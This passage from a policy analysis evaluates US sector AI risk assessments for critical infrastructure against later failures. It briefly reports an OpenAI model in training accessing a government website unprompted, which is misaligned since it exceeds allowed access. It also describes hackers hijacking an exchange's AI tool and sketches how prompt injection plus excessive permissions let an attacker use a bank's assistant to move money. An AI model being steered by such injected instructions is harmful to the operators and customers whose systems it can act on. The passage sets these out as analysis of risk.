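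The lists can also share contributors. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that the hospital staff who record a diagnosis in one French database are often responsible for reporting it to the others, which makes the estimated number of cases too low. Industry councils could cause a similar problem in the sector assessments, because they advised the agencies and some also publish their own lists.

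Two groups working separately can still make the same omission if they start from the same definition. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a system that ran two supposedly separate checks on satellite records. Both checks used the same definitions, and they failed together. This was a single incident, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But if an agency and its critics both use CISA's definition of an AI risk, both will leave out any danger outside it, and the large overlap between their lists will make both look thorough.

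Some risks are also much easier to think of than others. Almost anyone would list fraudulent emails written with AI, but very few people would think of growth on a chlorine sensor. Lists therefore overlap more than they would if all risks were equally easy to find, which makes the estimated total too low.

Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested the method on requirements documents that professionals at NASA had inspected. The researchers knew which faults the documents contained, so they could check the estimates, and most were too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough to use, and even with three the typical error was above 27%. With four or five, the best versions, which allowed for some faults being harder to find than others, had a typical error between 5% and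 16%. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates, and proposed a correction based on experience.

Adding lists improves an estimate of the true total only if someone understands how the lists are related. Jones and colleagues had three official lists with a total of 192,551 problem drug users in England. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the true number ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule for choosing a model would have selected the highest figure, which experts considered infeasible. Theodoro also found that estimates could be badly wrong with no sign of it in the output, so the only protection against such errors is to examine how people made the lists.

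Most of these errors make coverage look better than it is, so a calculated figure of 43% is usually best treated as a rough upper limit. The main exception is when a critic reads the assessment first and then deliberately lists what it lacks, which makes the overlap too small and the agency look worse than it should.

DHS could do this properly because it has all 17 assessments. It could ask four or more engineers in each sector to write their own lists without seeing the template, then compare them. People outside government can make the calculation only for the published texts, which are summaries.

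### Lists to compare with

Several organisations have published lists of AI risks for at least one of the sectors. The lists cover different dangers, countries and periods, so it would be a mistake to use their lengths in the formula. A reader can instead take one entry at a time, check whether anyone knew about that risk by January 2024, and look for it in the agency's text.

#### Georgetown's workshop

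*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in June 2024. The workshop brought together people from government, research and the energy, finance, water, communications and information technology sectors, but not the health or transport sectors.

The workshop's organisers had read the energy department's summary and the Treasury's report beforehand, so overlap between the workshop's risks and those in the two documents is poor evidence that the agencies were thorough. The workshop's list is more useful for the risks on it that are missing from those documents.

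One of the best examples arises before a company installs anything. To find out whether an AI system would help, an operator may need to map its own networks, and storing or sharing that map creates a target for attackers. This risk is specific enough to act on, because an operator can find out who has copies of the map. The participants also worried about AI that connects office computers to the equipment that runs a plant, since operators normally keep the two apart with firewalls. They were also concerned about staff pasting confidential information into an outside chatbot.

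The Georgetown researchers had some of the same difficulties as the agencies. They couldn't always tell what kind of AI a government document was describing. The energy summary, for example, discusses AI that helps control equipment but doesn't specify whether it is generative AI or an older kind. The researchers found the Environmental Protection Agency's material on water dated and short of detail, so they turned to academic journals. Nobody knew how many of the thousands of companies in these sectors used AI, or for what. An outside list can therefore miss the same failures as an official one if companies haven't disclosed them.

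#### Finance and health

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators in major economies, published a report on AI in November 2024. It warned that many banks might come to depend on the same few suppliers, and that similar models might lead many investors to buy or sell at the same time. It also discussed cyberattacks and poor-quality models and data.

The report came out ten months after the deadline, but the board had already warned about dependence on outside suppliers in a 2017 report on AI in finance, so a competent analyst could have included that risk in January 2024. The Treasury's cybersecurity report discusses suppliers but excludes financial stability. The danger of everyone selling at once is therefore a good risk to look for if the confidential assessment is ever published.

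ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, publishes a list of ten health technology hazards every year. The 2024 list included poor oversight of AI in medical technology. AI ranked first in 2025, and the misuse of chatbots ranked first in 2026. The yearly lists make it easier to tell what health officials could have known at a given time. But they focus on harm to patients, so they would be a poor guide to what might close a hospital.

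#### Carnegie and Australia

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, emphasise that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. Power grids and transport systems increasingly use AI, and AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications. They also expect AI to replace staff gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in when it fails. The paper came out in December 2026, almost three years after the deadline, so it is a better guide to what a current assessment should contain than to what the originals did wrong. But its point about mutual dependence is useful because the order covered only the use of AI in each sector.

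Australia publishes an annual review of the risks to its critical infrastructure. The Critical Infrastructure Security Centre's *Critical Infrastructure Annual Risk Review 2025* (2025) covers cyber and information risks, supply chains, physical threats, natural hazards and personnel. It also has chapters on how sectors depend on one another and on which risks deserve priority. A government can evidently publish something on these subjects every year without giving attackers a list of targets.

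*Critical Infrastructure AI Threat Rises in Australia* (Mills, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition calls AI a "dominant threat multiplier", where earlier editions had called it an emerging technology risk. According to Mills, the 2026 edition warns of less skilled attackers using AI to produce many variants of malware. It also treats AI-driven disinformation as a risk to infrastructure, because people who distrust the authorities may ignore them in an emergency. An operator can't tell from the new label what to change. The warning about disinformation is more useful, since an emergency service could plan for people ignoring its instructions.

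### Rules against hindsight

A failure can seem predictable in hindsight, so a reader who compares an assessment with later events needs to set the rules for the comparison before reading the assessment.

An agency should lose credit for leaving out a failure only if someone had published the essential facts by 28 January 2024, such as in an engineering paper, an accident report or a regulator's warning. The publication should describe how the failure could happen, but need not predict the event. For example, an analyst might have known that many customers on the same part of the grid could disconnect together, even though no analyst could have known which power line would fail on which evening.

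If a failure became knowable only later, it is a test of the next yearly edition.

The reader should also check whether the failure was within the order's scope. If it wasn't, the people who wrote the order are mainly responsible for the gap, though a careful agency could have pointed it out.

Finally, a match has to be specific. The published text should name the kind of system that failed, and either how it failed or why. A match with one of CISA's three categories should earn no credit, because the categories fit almost anything. Any incident with an attacker involves an attack using AI, an attack on AI, or both, and every other incident counts as a failure in design and implementation. That last category covers both a hospital chatbot that orders supplies by mistake and a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. A later failure would fit the categories whether or not the agency had foreseen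 it, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the match is almost no evidence of foresight.

Even a fair comparison with a single failure is limited evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that a good assessment names 70% of the knowable failure modes, a poor one names 20%, and each failure mode is equally likely to happen next. A good assessment is then about 0.38 times as likely as a poor one to miss the next failure (0.3 ÷ 0.8). After one miss, a reader who started at even odds would put the chance that the assessment was good at 27%. Three independent misses would reduce it to about 5%. In practice the evidence is weaker, because the failures that become news are often surprising, and even good assessments are more likely to miss those.

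### Energy: data centres that disconnected together

Power Magazine reports that on the evening of 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt power line from lightning failed, causing a lasting fault on the line. The line's automatic equipment kept trying to restore power, and each attempt made the voltage dip for nearby customers.

Many of those customers were data centres in Virginia. Data centres have backup power and are sensitive to voltage. Some stayed on the grid through the first voltage dips, but after several in quick succession their controls switched them to backup power and kept them there. Bauer (2025) calls this a "3 strikes you're out" approach in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*. About 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid almost at once, roughly the output of a large power station.

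A sudden loss of demand can be as troublesome as a loss of supply. Power stations briefly produce more than customers use, so the grid's frequency rises. Voltage rises too, and operators have to switch off equipment that supports it. If frequency or voltage goes too far outside its limits, generators can disconnect to protect themselves and cause a blackout, though that didn't happen in Virginia.

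The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, investigated and warned in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that large amounts of data centre and cryptocurrency mining demand can drop off the grid even when its protection clears a fault normally. The operators had not anticipated the loss, according to the American Public Power Association's summary, and the grid had no history of losing so much demand at once in response to a fault.

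This failure is difficult to score because it didn't involve an energy company using AI. The data centres presumably ran many kinds of software, and NERC's warning would still apply if none of them ran AI. An agency that kept strictly to the order could therefore leave it out. None of the four risk categories in the energy department's summary obviously covers the electricity that AI consumes.

It is also unclear how much an analyst could have known by the deadline. Engineers who designed data centres knew how their backup systems worked, and grid operators in Texas and the eastern US began recording losses of demand from cryptocurrency mines in late 2023. But someone would have had to connect these facts to realise that dozens of data centres might respond to the same fault in the same way. The omission is therefore more a fault of the order than of the energy department. The danger would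 have been much easier to find if the order had covered harm to each sector from AI's demand for power and water, as well as from the sector's own use of AI.

The case against later assessments would be much stronger. About 1,500 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid in the same part of Virginia on 17 February 2025, according to PJM, which runs the grid there. The largest loss PJM had ever seen followed on 22 July 2026. Supply and demand were back within limits after nine minutes, and NERC allows 30. The chair of PJM's operating committee said that the data centres were too sensitive and were disconnecting too early.

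### Finance: an exchange's own AI tool

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea. According to Binance's investigation, the hackers' months of preparation included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

The security executive Ori Segal argued in *The Jerusalem Post* that the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the hackers needed no AI for the other steps. An assessment that left out this kind of attack missed little if the tool only saved the hackers time, but the omission is serious if the tool gave them access they couldn't have got by deceiving an employee.

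The general danger was publicly known before the deadline. In August 2023 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit group, listed ten weaknesses of software built on language models. They included inputs that make a model follow an attacker's instructions, and models with permission to do more than their job requires. An analyst could have combined these two and described how an attacker could take over a bank's AI assistant and use its access to move money or read passwords.

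Evasion is the closest of the four kinds of attack on AI systems in the Treasury's report, since it also depends on a carefully chosen input. But the report describes evasion as a way to get a particular answer from a model, while an attacker who controls an assistant can also get it to take actions. Hogan Lovells' summary of the DHS guidelines doesn't list this kind of attack separately either.

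This looks like a real omission from the public texts. But it would be unfair to give it much weight, because few banks had given AI tools this kind of access in January 2024 and Binance is not a typical American financial institution. The Treasury might also have covered the danger in its confidential assessment.

### Health: doctors who did worse without AI

Some failures appear only after the AI is switched off. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported a possible case in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. They studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors used it for some examinations but not others.

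The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of them in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI and paid less attention without it. But this wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes at the centres, such as a heavier workload, could explain part of the difference.

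If the researchers are right, a hospital that loses its AI in a cyberattack or a power cut could provide worse care than it did before it bought the system. An assessment that lists "staff will work without the AI" as a safeguard would then be overconfident.

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* described how operators lose manual skills when a machine does their work, and then have to take over in the most difficult conditions. Analysts could have known about this mechanism decades before the deadline. The DHS guidelines mention relying too much on AI as a failure of design and implementation. That is more precise than naming the category alone, but it deserves little credit because it identifies no system or effect. Without a public summary from HHS, nobody outside government can tell whether its officials went further.

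### Transport: robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. They crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for remote staff to check its interpretation of the situation. So many cars did this at once that requests piled up, and some cars waited in the road for a reply.

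Each part of the system worked roughly as intended, with cautious cars and people available to help them. But demand for that help depended on events outside the company, and a single power cut produced hundreds of uncertain situations at once. An analyst who studied only one car at one dark junction would have found nothing alarming.

A similar failure had already happened in the same city in August 2023, when several Cruise robotaxis stopped together and blocked streets in the North Beach neighbourhood. Cruise said that a music festival had overloaded the mobile network and delayed communication with the cars. By the deadline, an analyst could therefore have known that a whole fleet might stop if its link to remote staff became too slow, and could have asked what else might slow that link.

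The failure started in the energy sector, spread to the city's traffic lights and ended up obstructing roads that emergency services also use. A transport assessment might leave it out because the power cut falls under energy, and an energy assessment might leave it out because the cars fall under transport. The public has not seen the results of CISA's workshop on risks that cross sectors. A reader of any sector assessment can check whether it includes at least one failure that begins in another sector and gives a number for each safeguard that depends on people, such as how many cars one remote worker can help at a time.

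### Scoring the four failures

| Failure | Within the order's scope? | Knowable by January 2024? | In the published texts? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres leave the grid together | Doubtful | The mechanism perhaps, the scale probably not | Not in the energy summary's risk categories | A gap in the order more than in the assessment |
| Hackers hijack a company's AI tool | Yes | Yes, in general terms | Not among the Treasury's four kinds of attack | An omission from the public texts |
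| Doctors do worse when the AI is off | Yes, if it affects how hospitals cope with an outage | Yes | Only as relying on AI too much | Little credit for the guidelines, and no verdict on the assessment |
| A power cut overwhelms robotaxis' remote staff | Yes | Yes | No transport summary to check | No verdict on the assessment |

These four failures were not chosen at random, so the table can't be used to estimate coverage. The two failures with the best evidence that officials could have known about them are in the two sectors without a public summary, so readers can't check whether the assessments included them. If HHS and the transport agencies released even a list of failure modes without company names, readers could settle both cases in a few minutes.

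Later editions should also be judged by what was known when they were written. NERC published its review of the Virginia incident on 8 January 2025, about three weeks before the second round of assessments was due. An energy assessment written that month that didn't mention data centres would have been much harder to excuse than the original. Mills reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model in training accessed an Australian government website without anyone prompting it to misbehave. Few officials could have described that failure in January 2024, but an agency revising its assessment in early 2027 should be able to.

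## Did the assessments change anything?

There is little public evidence that the January 2024 assessments led to a new safeguard at any power station, bank, hospital or railway. DHS used them to write general advice for companies, and CISA wrote a better template for the next round. President Trump revoked the order less than two weeks before that round was due, and no agency is known to have submitted a second assessment.

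### Following one risk from the page to the plant

A reader can find out whether a stated risk led to any change by following it through six links. The example here is the invented waterworks whose software adds too much chlorine.

| Link | Example | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Growth on the only chlorine sensor makes it read too low | The assessment |
| Safeguard | A second sensor, and a fixed limit on the dose | The assessment, or later guidance |
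| Responsible owner | A named federal office for the advice, and the plant manager for the work | Action plans and letters to companies |
| Money or rule | A grant for small waterworks, or a rule that requires dose limits | Budget requests, grant notices and the Federal Register |
| Action | Plants install the sensors and set the limits | Purchase records, inspections and industry surveys |
| Check | An inspector feeds the software a false low reading to see whether the limit holds | Test results and incident reports |

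There are five steps from the first link to the last. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, only 17% of risks reach the end (0.7⁵). Even at 90% a step, only 59% do. Readers should therefore expect many broken chains and look at where each one broke. Ten of the 17 assessments didn't connect any safeguard to a risk, which is a fault in the documents. But if an agency had asked for a grant and Congress had refused, the assessment would still have served its purpose.

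People without access to the assessments have to start with a new rule or grant and look for its origins in the documents that explain it. Federal agencies usually justify proposed rules at length, so a reference to a sector assessment would be easy to find. The lack of a reference is weaker evidence, because officials may avoid citing a confidential document.

An action that follows an assessment may have had another cause. The assessment deserves little credit if the agency requested money for the action before the assessment began, or if another law already required the action. It deserves more if the action includes an unusual detail from the assessment. For example, if the assessment described growth on sensors and a later rule on chlorine dosing mentioned it, that would suggest the assessment influenced the rule, as long as no earlier policy document had mentioned such growth.

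With enough cases, a reader could also compare the risks listed in an assessment with similar unlisted ones. Suppose companies adopt safeguards against 6 of 20 listed risks and 4 of 20 unlisted ones within two years. Companies would probably have addressed about four of the listed risks without the assessment, so it accounts for about two of the six. Even two may be too high, because officials tend to list risks that already worry the industry. With so few cases, the difference could also easily be due to chance.

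### What followed in 2024

The DHS guidelines of April 2024 are the clearest product of the assessments, though DHS also drew on existing government policy, according to GAO. The order required guidelines by that month regardless, so the assessments could have affected only their content. The passages on how sectors were using AI clearly depended on the assessments, but most of the general advice could have come from the federal AI risk framework.

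Companies were free to ignore the guidelines. The White House had until 22 December 2024 to coordinate steps towards making them mandatory. No agency is known to have proposed a rule based on them by then, and the order ended four weeks later.

CISA started preparing for the second round in May 2024, when it briefed the lead agencies on requirements and dates. It held two workshops in July and issued the revised template in August. The template's new sections on consequences for each sector and on risks that cross sectors suggest that CISA had learned from the first round. But GAO had been auditing the assessments since February, and some of the improvements may be due to the audit. Officials who hear an auditor ask about a missing item have a good reason to add it before the report comes out.

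The template's weakness on likelihood was harder to excuse in August 2024 than a year earlier, because that April President Biden had signed NSM-22, a national security memorandum on infrastructure. It requires risk assessments to consider "all threats and hazards, likelihood, vulnerabilities, and consequences" (text from the American Presidency Project). It also required DHS to prepare a national plan for managing infrastructure risk every two years, which would have been an obvious place to turn the sector assessments into priorities.

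In November 2024 DHS published a framework of roles and responsibilities for AI in critical infrastructure. It divides voluntary recommendations among cloud computing companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and public bodies. This helps with the third link, because a power company can see which precautions it should take and which it should expect from the developer of a model. But the framework covers infrastructure in general and doesn't assign an owner to any particular risk in the sector assessments. CISA officials told GAO that the framework addresses the size of the harm but not its likelihood.

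The U.S. Department of Energy made the most specific promises, but it doesn't appear to have published the updated assessment it planned for the end of 2024, or an account of any of that summer's listening sessions. It may have held the sessions in private, or sent DHS an update without releasing it, but an outsider has no reason to assume that it did.

According to MeriTalk, the energy report listed eight next steps for CESER, the Department of Energy's energy security office. They included an internal plan for managing AI's benefits and risks, which an outsider would probably never see, and support for research, which is easier to trace. CESER now runs AI-FORTS, a programme to develop AI for energy security. The department's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* presents the programme as part of President Trump's AI plans, so the department could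 well have created it without the 2024 assessment, even if it looks like the promised research.

### The second round

DHS expected the second round of assessments by the end of January 2025, but Trump revoked the order on 20 January. Two days later, the law firm Wiley wrote in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) that the fate of many projects under the order was uncertain.

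The agencies had received the revised template five months earlier, so some probably had drafts. Agencies may withhold drafts from Freedom of Information requests if the drafts record internal deliberations. These drafts would be especially useful for judging the first round because they would show what the authors did with more time.

Trump's revocation did not stop agencies from assessing AI risks. It left in place the January 2021 statute, which gives them a general duty to assess risks to their sectors. But two decisions in March 2025 made them less likely to continue.

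On 13 March, DHS ended the arrangements under which officials and companies had discussed infrastructure since 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service. These included the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which let them meet confidentially. Smart Cities Dive reported that infrastructure operators were frustrated and alarmed. The decision also made it harder for agencies to ask companies which AI systems they run.

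A few days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14239, which called on state and local governments to take more responsibility for preparedness. It also gave the national security adviser 180 days, until mid-September 2025, to review federal infrastructure policy, including NSM-22. DHS paused its work under NSM-22 while it waited for the review. The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that the policy documents required by the order were still not available.

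In July 2026 DHS told GAO that agencies could not develop any sector-specific risk assessments until the review was finished, and that CISA would then work with them on new ones "as appropriate". The delay therefore affects sector-specific assessments of every kind, including those on AI. DHS's response also leaves open whether AI will get separate assessments again.

GAO's recommendation that DHS fix its template therefore remained open. DHS first expected to finish by 31 March 2025, then moved its target to 31 March 2027. If DHS meets that date and agencies again get 90 days, the next assessments will arrive at the end of June 2027, almost three and a half years after the first.

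GAO's recommendation is much easier to track than any risk in the assessments. GAO named the problem, the remedy and the responsible department, and it publishes the recommendation's status. A reader can see that DHS has not carried out the remedy and can read its explanation. An agency could publish a similar list of its most serious AI risks, replacing any description that might help an attacker with a code number.

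### What the government ordered instead

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and security. The order directs agencies to strengthen cyber defences and sets up a voluntary review of advanced AI models. It does not require AI risk assessments for the infrastructure sectors, and no other order from 2026 appears to require them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the order's tasks. The table shows the tasks closest to infrastructure, with the lead body for each. The last column suggests what an outsider could look for.

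| Task | Lead body | Due | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue binding cybersecurity directives for civilian agencies, and extend cyber defence tools to states and infrastructure operators | CISA | 2 July | Published directives, and operators who have received the tools |
| Set up a clearinghouse for information on AI-related vulnerabilities and threats | Treasury | 2 July | Warnings that reach companies in time to act |
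| Identify grants for research on finding vulnerabilities with AI | Office of Management and Budget | 2 July | Grant notices |
| Develop a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models, and a voluntary framework for access before release | National Security Agency | 1 August | Companies that say they have taken part |
| Widen the routes for hiring cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August | Job notices and the number of people hired |

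The public record doesn't show clearly how many of these tasks the agencies finished on time. The Congressional Research Service published its account on 9 July, a week after the first due date, and did not report any task as complete. It noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The order left agencies to define which models the review would cover.

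The short deadlines are less worrying here than they were for the sector assessments, because most of the tasks would produce something people can use or test. An agency can still meet the 2 July deadline by setting up a clearinghouse that shares no warnings, but the companies that should receive them will know it isn't working. Vagueness in a confidential assessment is harder to detect because it doesn't inconvenience anyone.

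Under the voluntary review, companies can give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies. This could reveal that a model is good at breaking into the software that runs waterworks, but not that a particular waterworks has only one chlorine sensor or that a utility's old forecasting model is becoming less accurate. The review can therefore partly replace the work on attacks using AI, but it is a poor substitute for the work on failures in design and implementation.

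The Congressional Research Service sees a broader shift in federal policy from AI safety to security against outside threats. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on national security agencies' use of AI. It calls for closer partnerships with AI companies and for protecting advanced models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

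CISA has also become less prominent. In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure organisations, AI companies and civil society. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible role in it. CISA's strategic plan, published later that month, mentions AI only briefly, according to Geller (2026) in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*. The plan puts more emphasis on supply-chain security, which was one of the energy department's four categories of AI risk in 2024. But supply-chain security was a federal concern long before then, so the overlap is weak evidence that the assessments influenced the plan.

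### How often required analysis changes a decision

Governments have required other kinds of analysis for decades, and researchers have studied whether officials use it. They often find no visible effect, but a few analyses have been extremely valuable.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed 15 of its own economic analyses in *EPA's Use of Benefit-Cost Analysis* (1987). The analyses cost about $10 million, and the agency estimated that they led to improvements worth more than $10 billion across three rules. One of those rules cut the lead allowed in a gallon of leaded petrol from 1.1 grams to 0.1 grams. The EPA had an interest in a flattering result, but even if its estimate was 100 times too high, the improvements were still worth about ten times what the analyses cost.

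The sector assessments could also have been worthwhile without changing many decisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that the 17 assessments cost $200,000 each, or $3.4 million in total. They would pay for themselves if they had more than a 17% chance of preventing a $20 million accident.

Richard Morgenstern's *Economic Analyses at EPA* (1997) collected case studies of 12 rules, many of the studies written by people who had been involved in the rulemaking. According to the case studies, economic analysis helped to reduce the costs of all 12 rules and increase the benefits of five. Participants can describe influence that nobody recorded, but they may also overestimate the importance of their own work.

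*The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008* (2012), by Jerry Ellig and Patrick McLaughlin, relies only on published documents and covers the same 45 rules as their work on rushed rules. Only a minority of the rules came with evidence that the agency had used its analysis in a significant decision. Agencies appeared to use better analyses more, perhaps because good analysis persuades officials, or because officials put more effort into analyses they intend to use.

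*The Triumph of Regulatory Politics* (Shapiro and Morrall, 2012) compared 109 major rules and found that those with more informative analyses did not have larger net benefits. Politics seemed to matter more, and the rules with the largest net benefits tended to be those that attracted few public comments. The benefits and costs were the agencies' own estimates, so the comparison depends on their accuracy. Politics also decided what happened to the sector assessments. Trump cancelled the whole order, and nothing suggests that the assessments' contents were the reason.

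Environmental impact assessment is a closer comparison, because it also requires officials to predict harm. Since 1970, US federal agencies have had to describe the likely environmental effects of major projects before approving them, though they don't have to choose the least harmful option. In a 2007 review, Stephen Jay and colleagues concluded that environmental impact assessment had relatively limited influence on decisions around the world.

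In a study published in 1987, Paul Culhane checked 239 forecasts from 29 American environmental impact statements against what happened. Fewer than a third were clearly accurate, but few were clearly wrong, because many were too vague to test. For example, if a statement says only that a project "may affect" a river, an inspector can't later check whether it was right.

Outsiders can also use an environmental impact statement in ways they couldn't use a sector assessment. The agency has to publish it and respond to comments, and opponents can ask a court to stop the project if the analysis is inadequate. A community group near a chemical plant couldn't read the chemical sector's AI assessment, let alone challenge it. If public analysis with legal consequences often has little influence, a confidential assessment without them probably has less.

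### Knowledge and contacts that leave no record

A defender of the assessments could reply that they mainly helped the people who prepared them. An official who spent January 2024 asking utilities about their AI systems might know which engineer to phone when one of those systems fails. Nobody would record that knowledge in a budget or a rule, so anyone tracing the assessments' effects through documents would miss it.

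Environmental assessment offers some support for this view. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), Serge Taylor studied the US Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. Both agencies hired environmental specialists to write their impact statements, and these specialists could influence projects from inside, often before anyone wrote a formal proposal. Taylor thought they had this influence partly because outside critics could challenge a weak statement in court. The officials who wrote the sector assessments had no such outside pressure to cite.

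There is less evidence that the sector assessments created new contacts. In January 2024, Robert Mayer of the trade group USTelecom praised CISA's openness and attributed its cooperation with industry to many years of building partnerships (Mitchell, 2024, *Telecom sector leader sees strong collaboration in CISA work*). CISA therefore already had good contacts in at least one sector. The assessments may have created more contacts in sectors where agencies knew fewer companies, but may also have been harder to write there.

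Some of what people learned has probably been lost. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA has begun a yearlong review of its capabilities as it rebuilds after staffing cuts. If a quarter of the people who worked on the assessments left each year, only 42% would remain after three years. Companies change too, as engineers move to new jobs and replace the systems they described.

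In July 2026, about 16 months after closing the partnership council, DHS announced a replacement called ANCHOR-CI. CISA will manage it and appoint members from industry, trade associations, and state and local governments. This may restore some of the contacts, but CyberScoop reports that key meetings will be exempt from public transparency laws. Companies may speak more freely as a result, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a safeguard began with a conversation there.

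An auditor with access to an agency could test the claim about contacts by counting its meetings and calls with companies about AI. The count almost certainly rose between October 2023 and January 2024, since officials needed information for the assessments. If the work built lasting relationships, the count should have stayed above its earlier level after the deadline. The auditor would have to stop the comparison in March 2025, when DHS closed the partnership council, and allow for growing general interest in AI. Contacts about other new technologies could serve as a rough baseline.

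Knowledge is easier to test with an exercise. An agency could describe an invented failure, such as a forecasting model that underestimates demand during a cold spell, to staff who worked on an assessment and to similar colleagues who didn't. It could then measure how long each person takes to reach someone at a utility who can check the model, and whether they ask about the training data and the spare power stations. People who worked on the assessment may do better only because managers chose the most knowledgeable staff for it. To rule this out, an agency with more qualified volunteers than places on its next assessment could choose among them at random and give both groups the exercise a year later.
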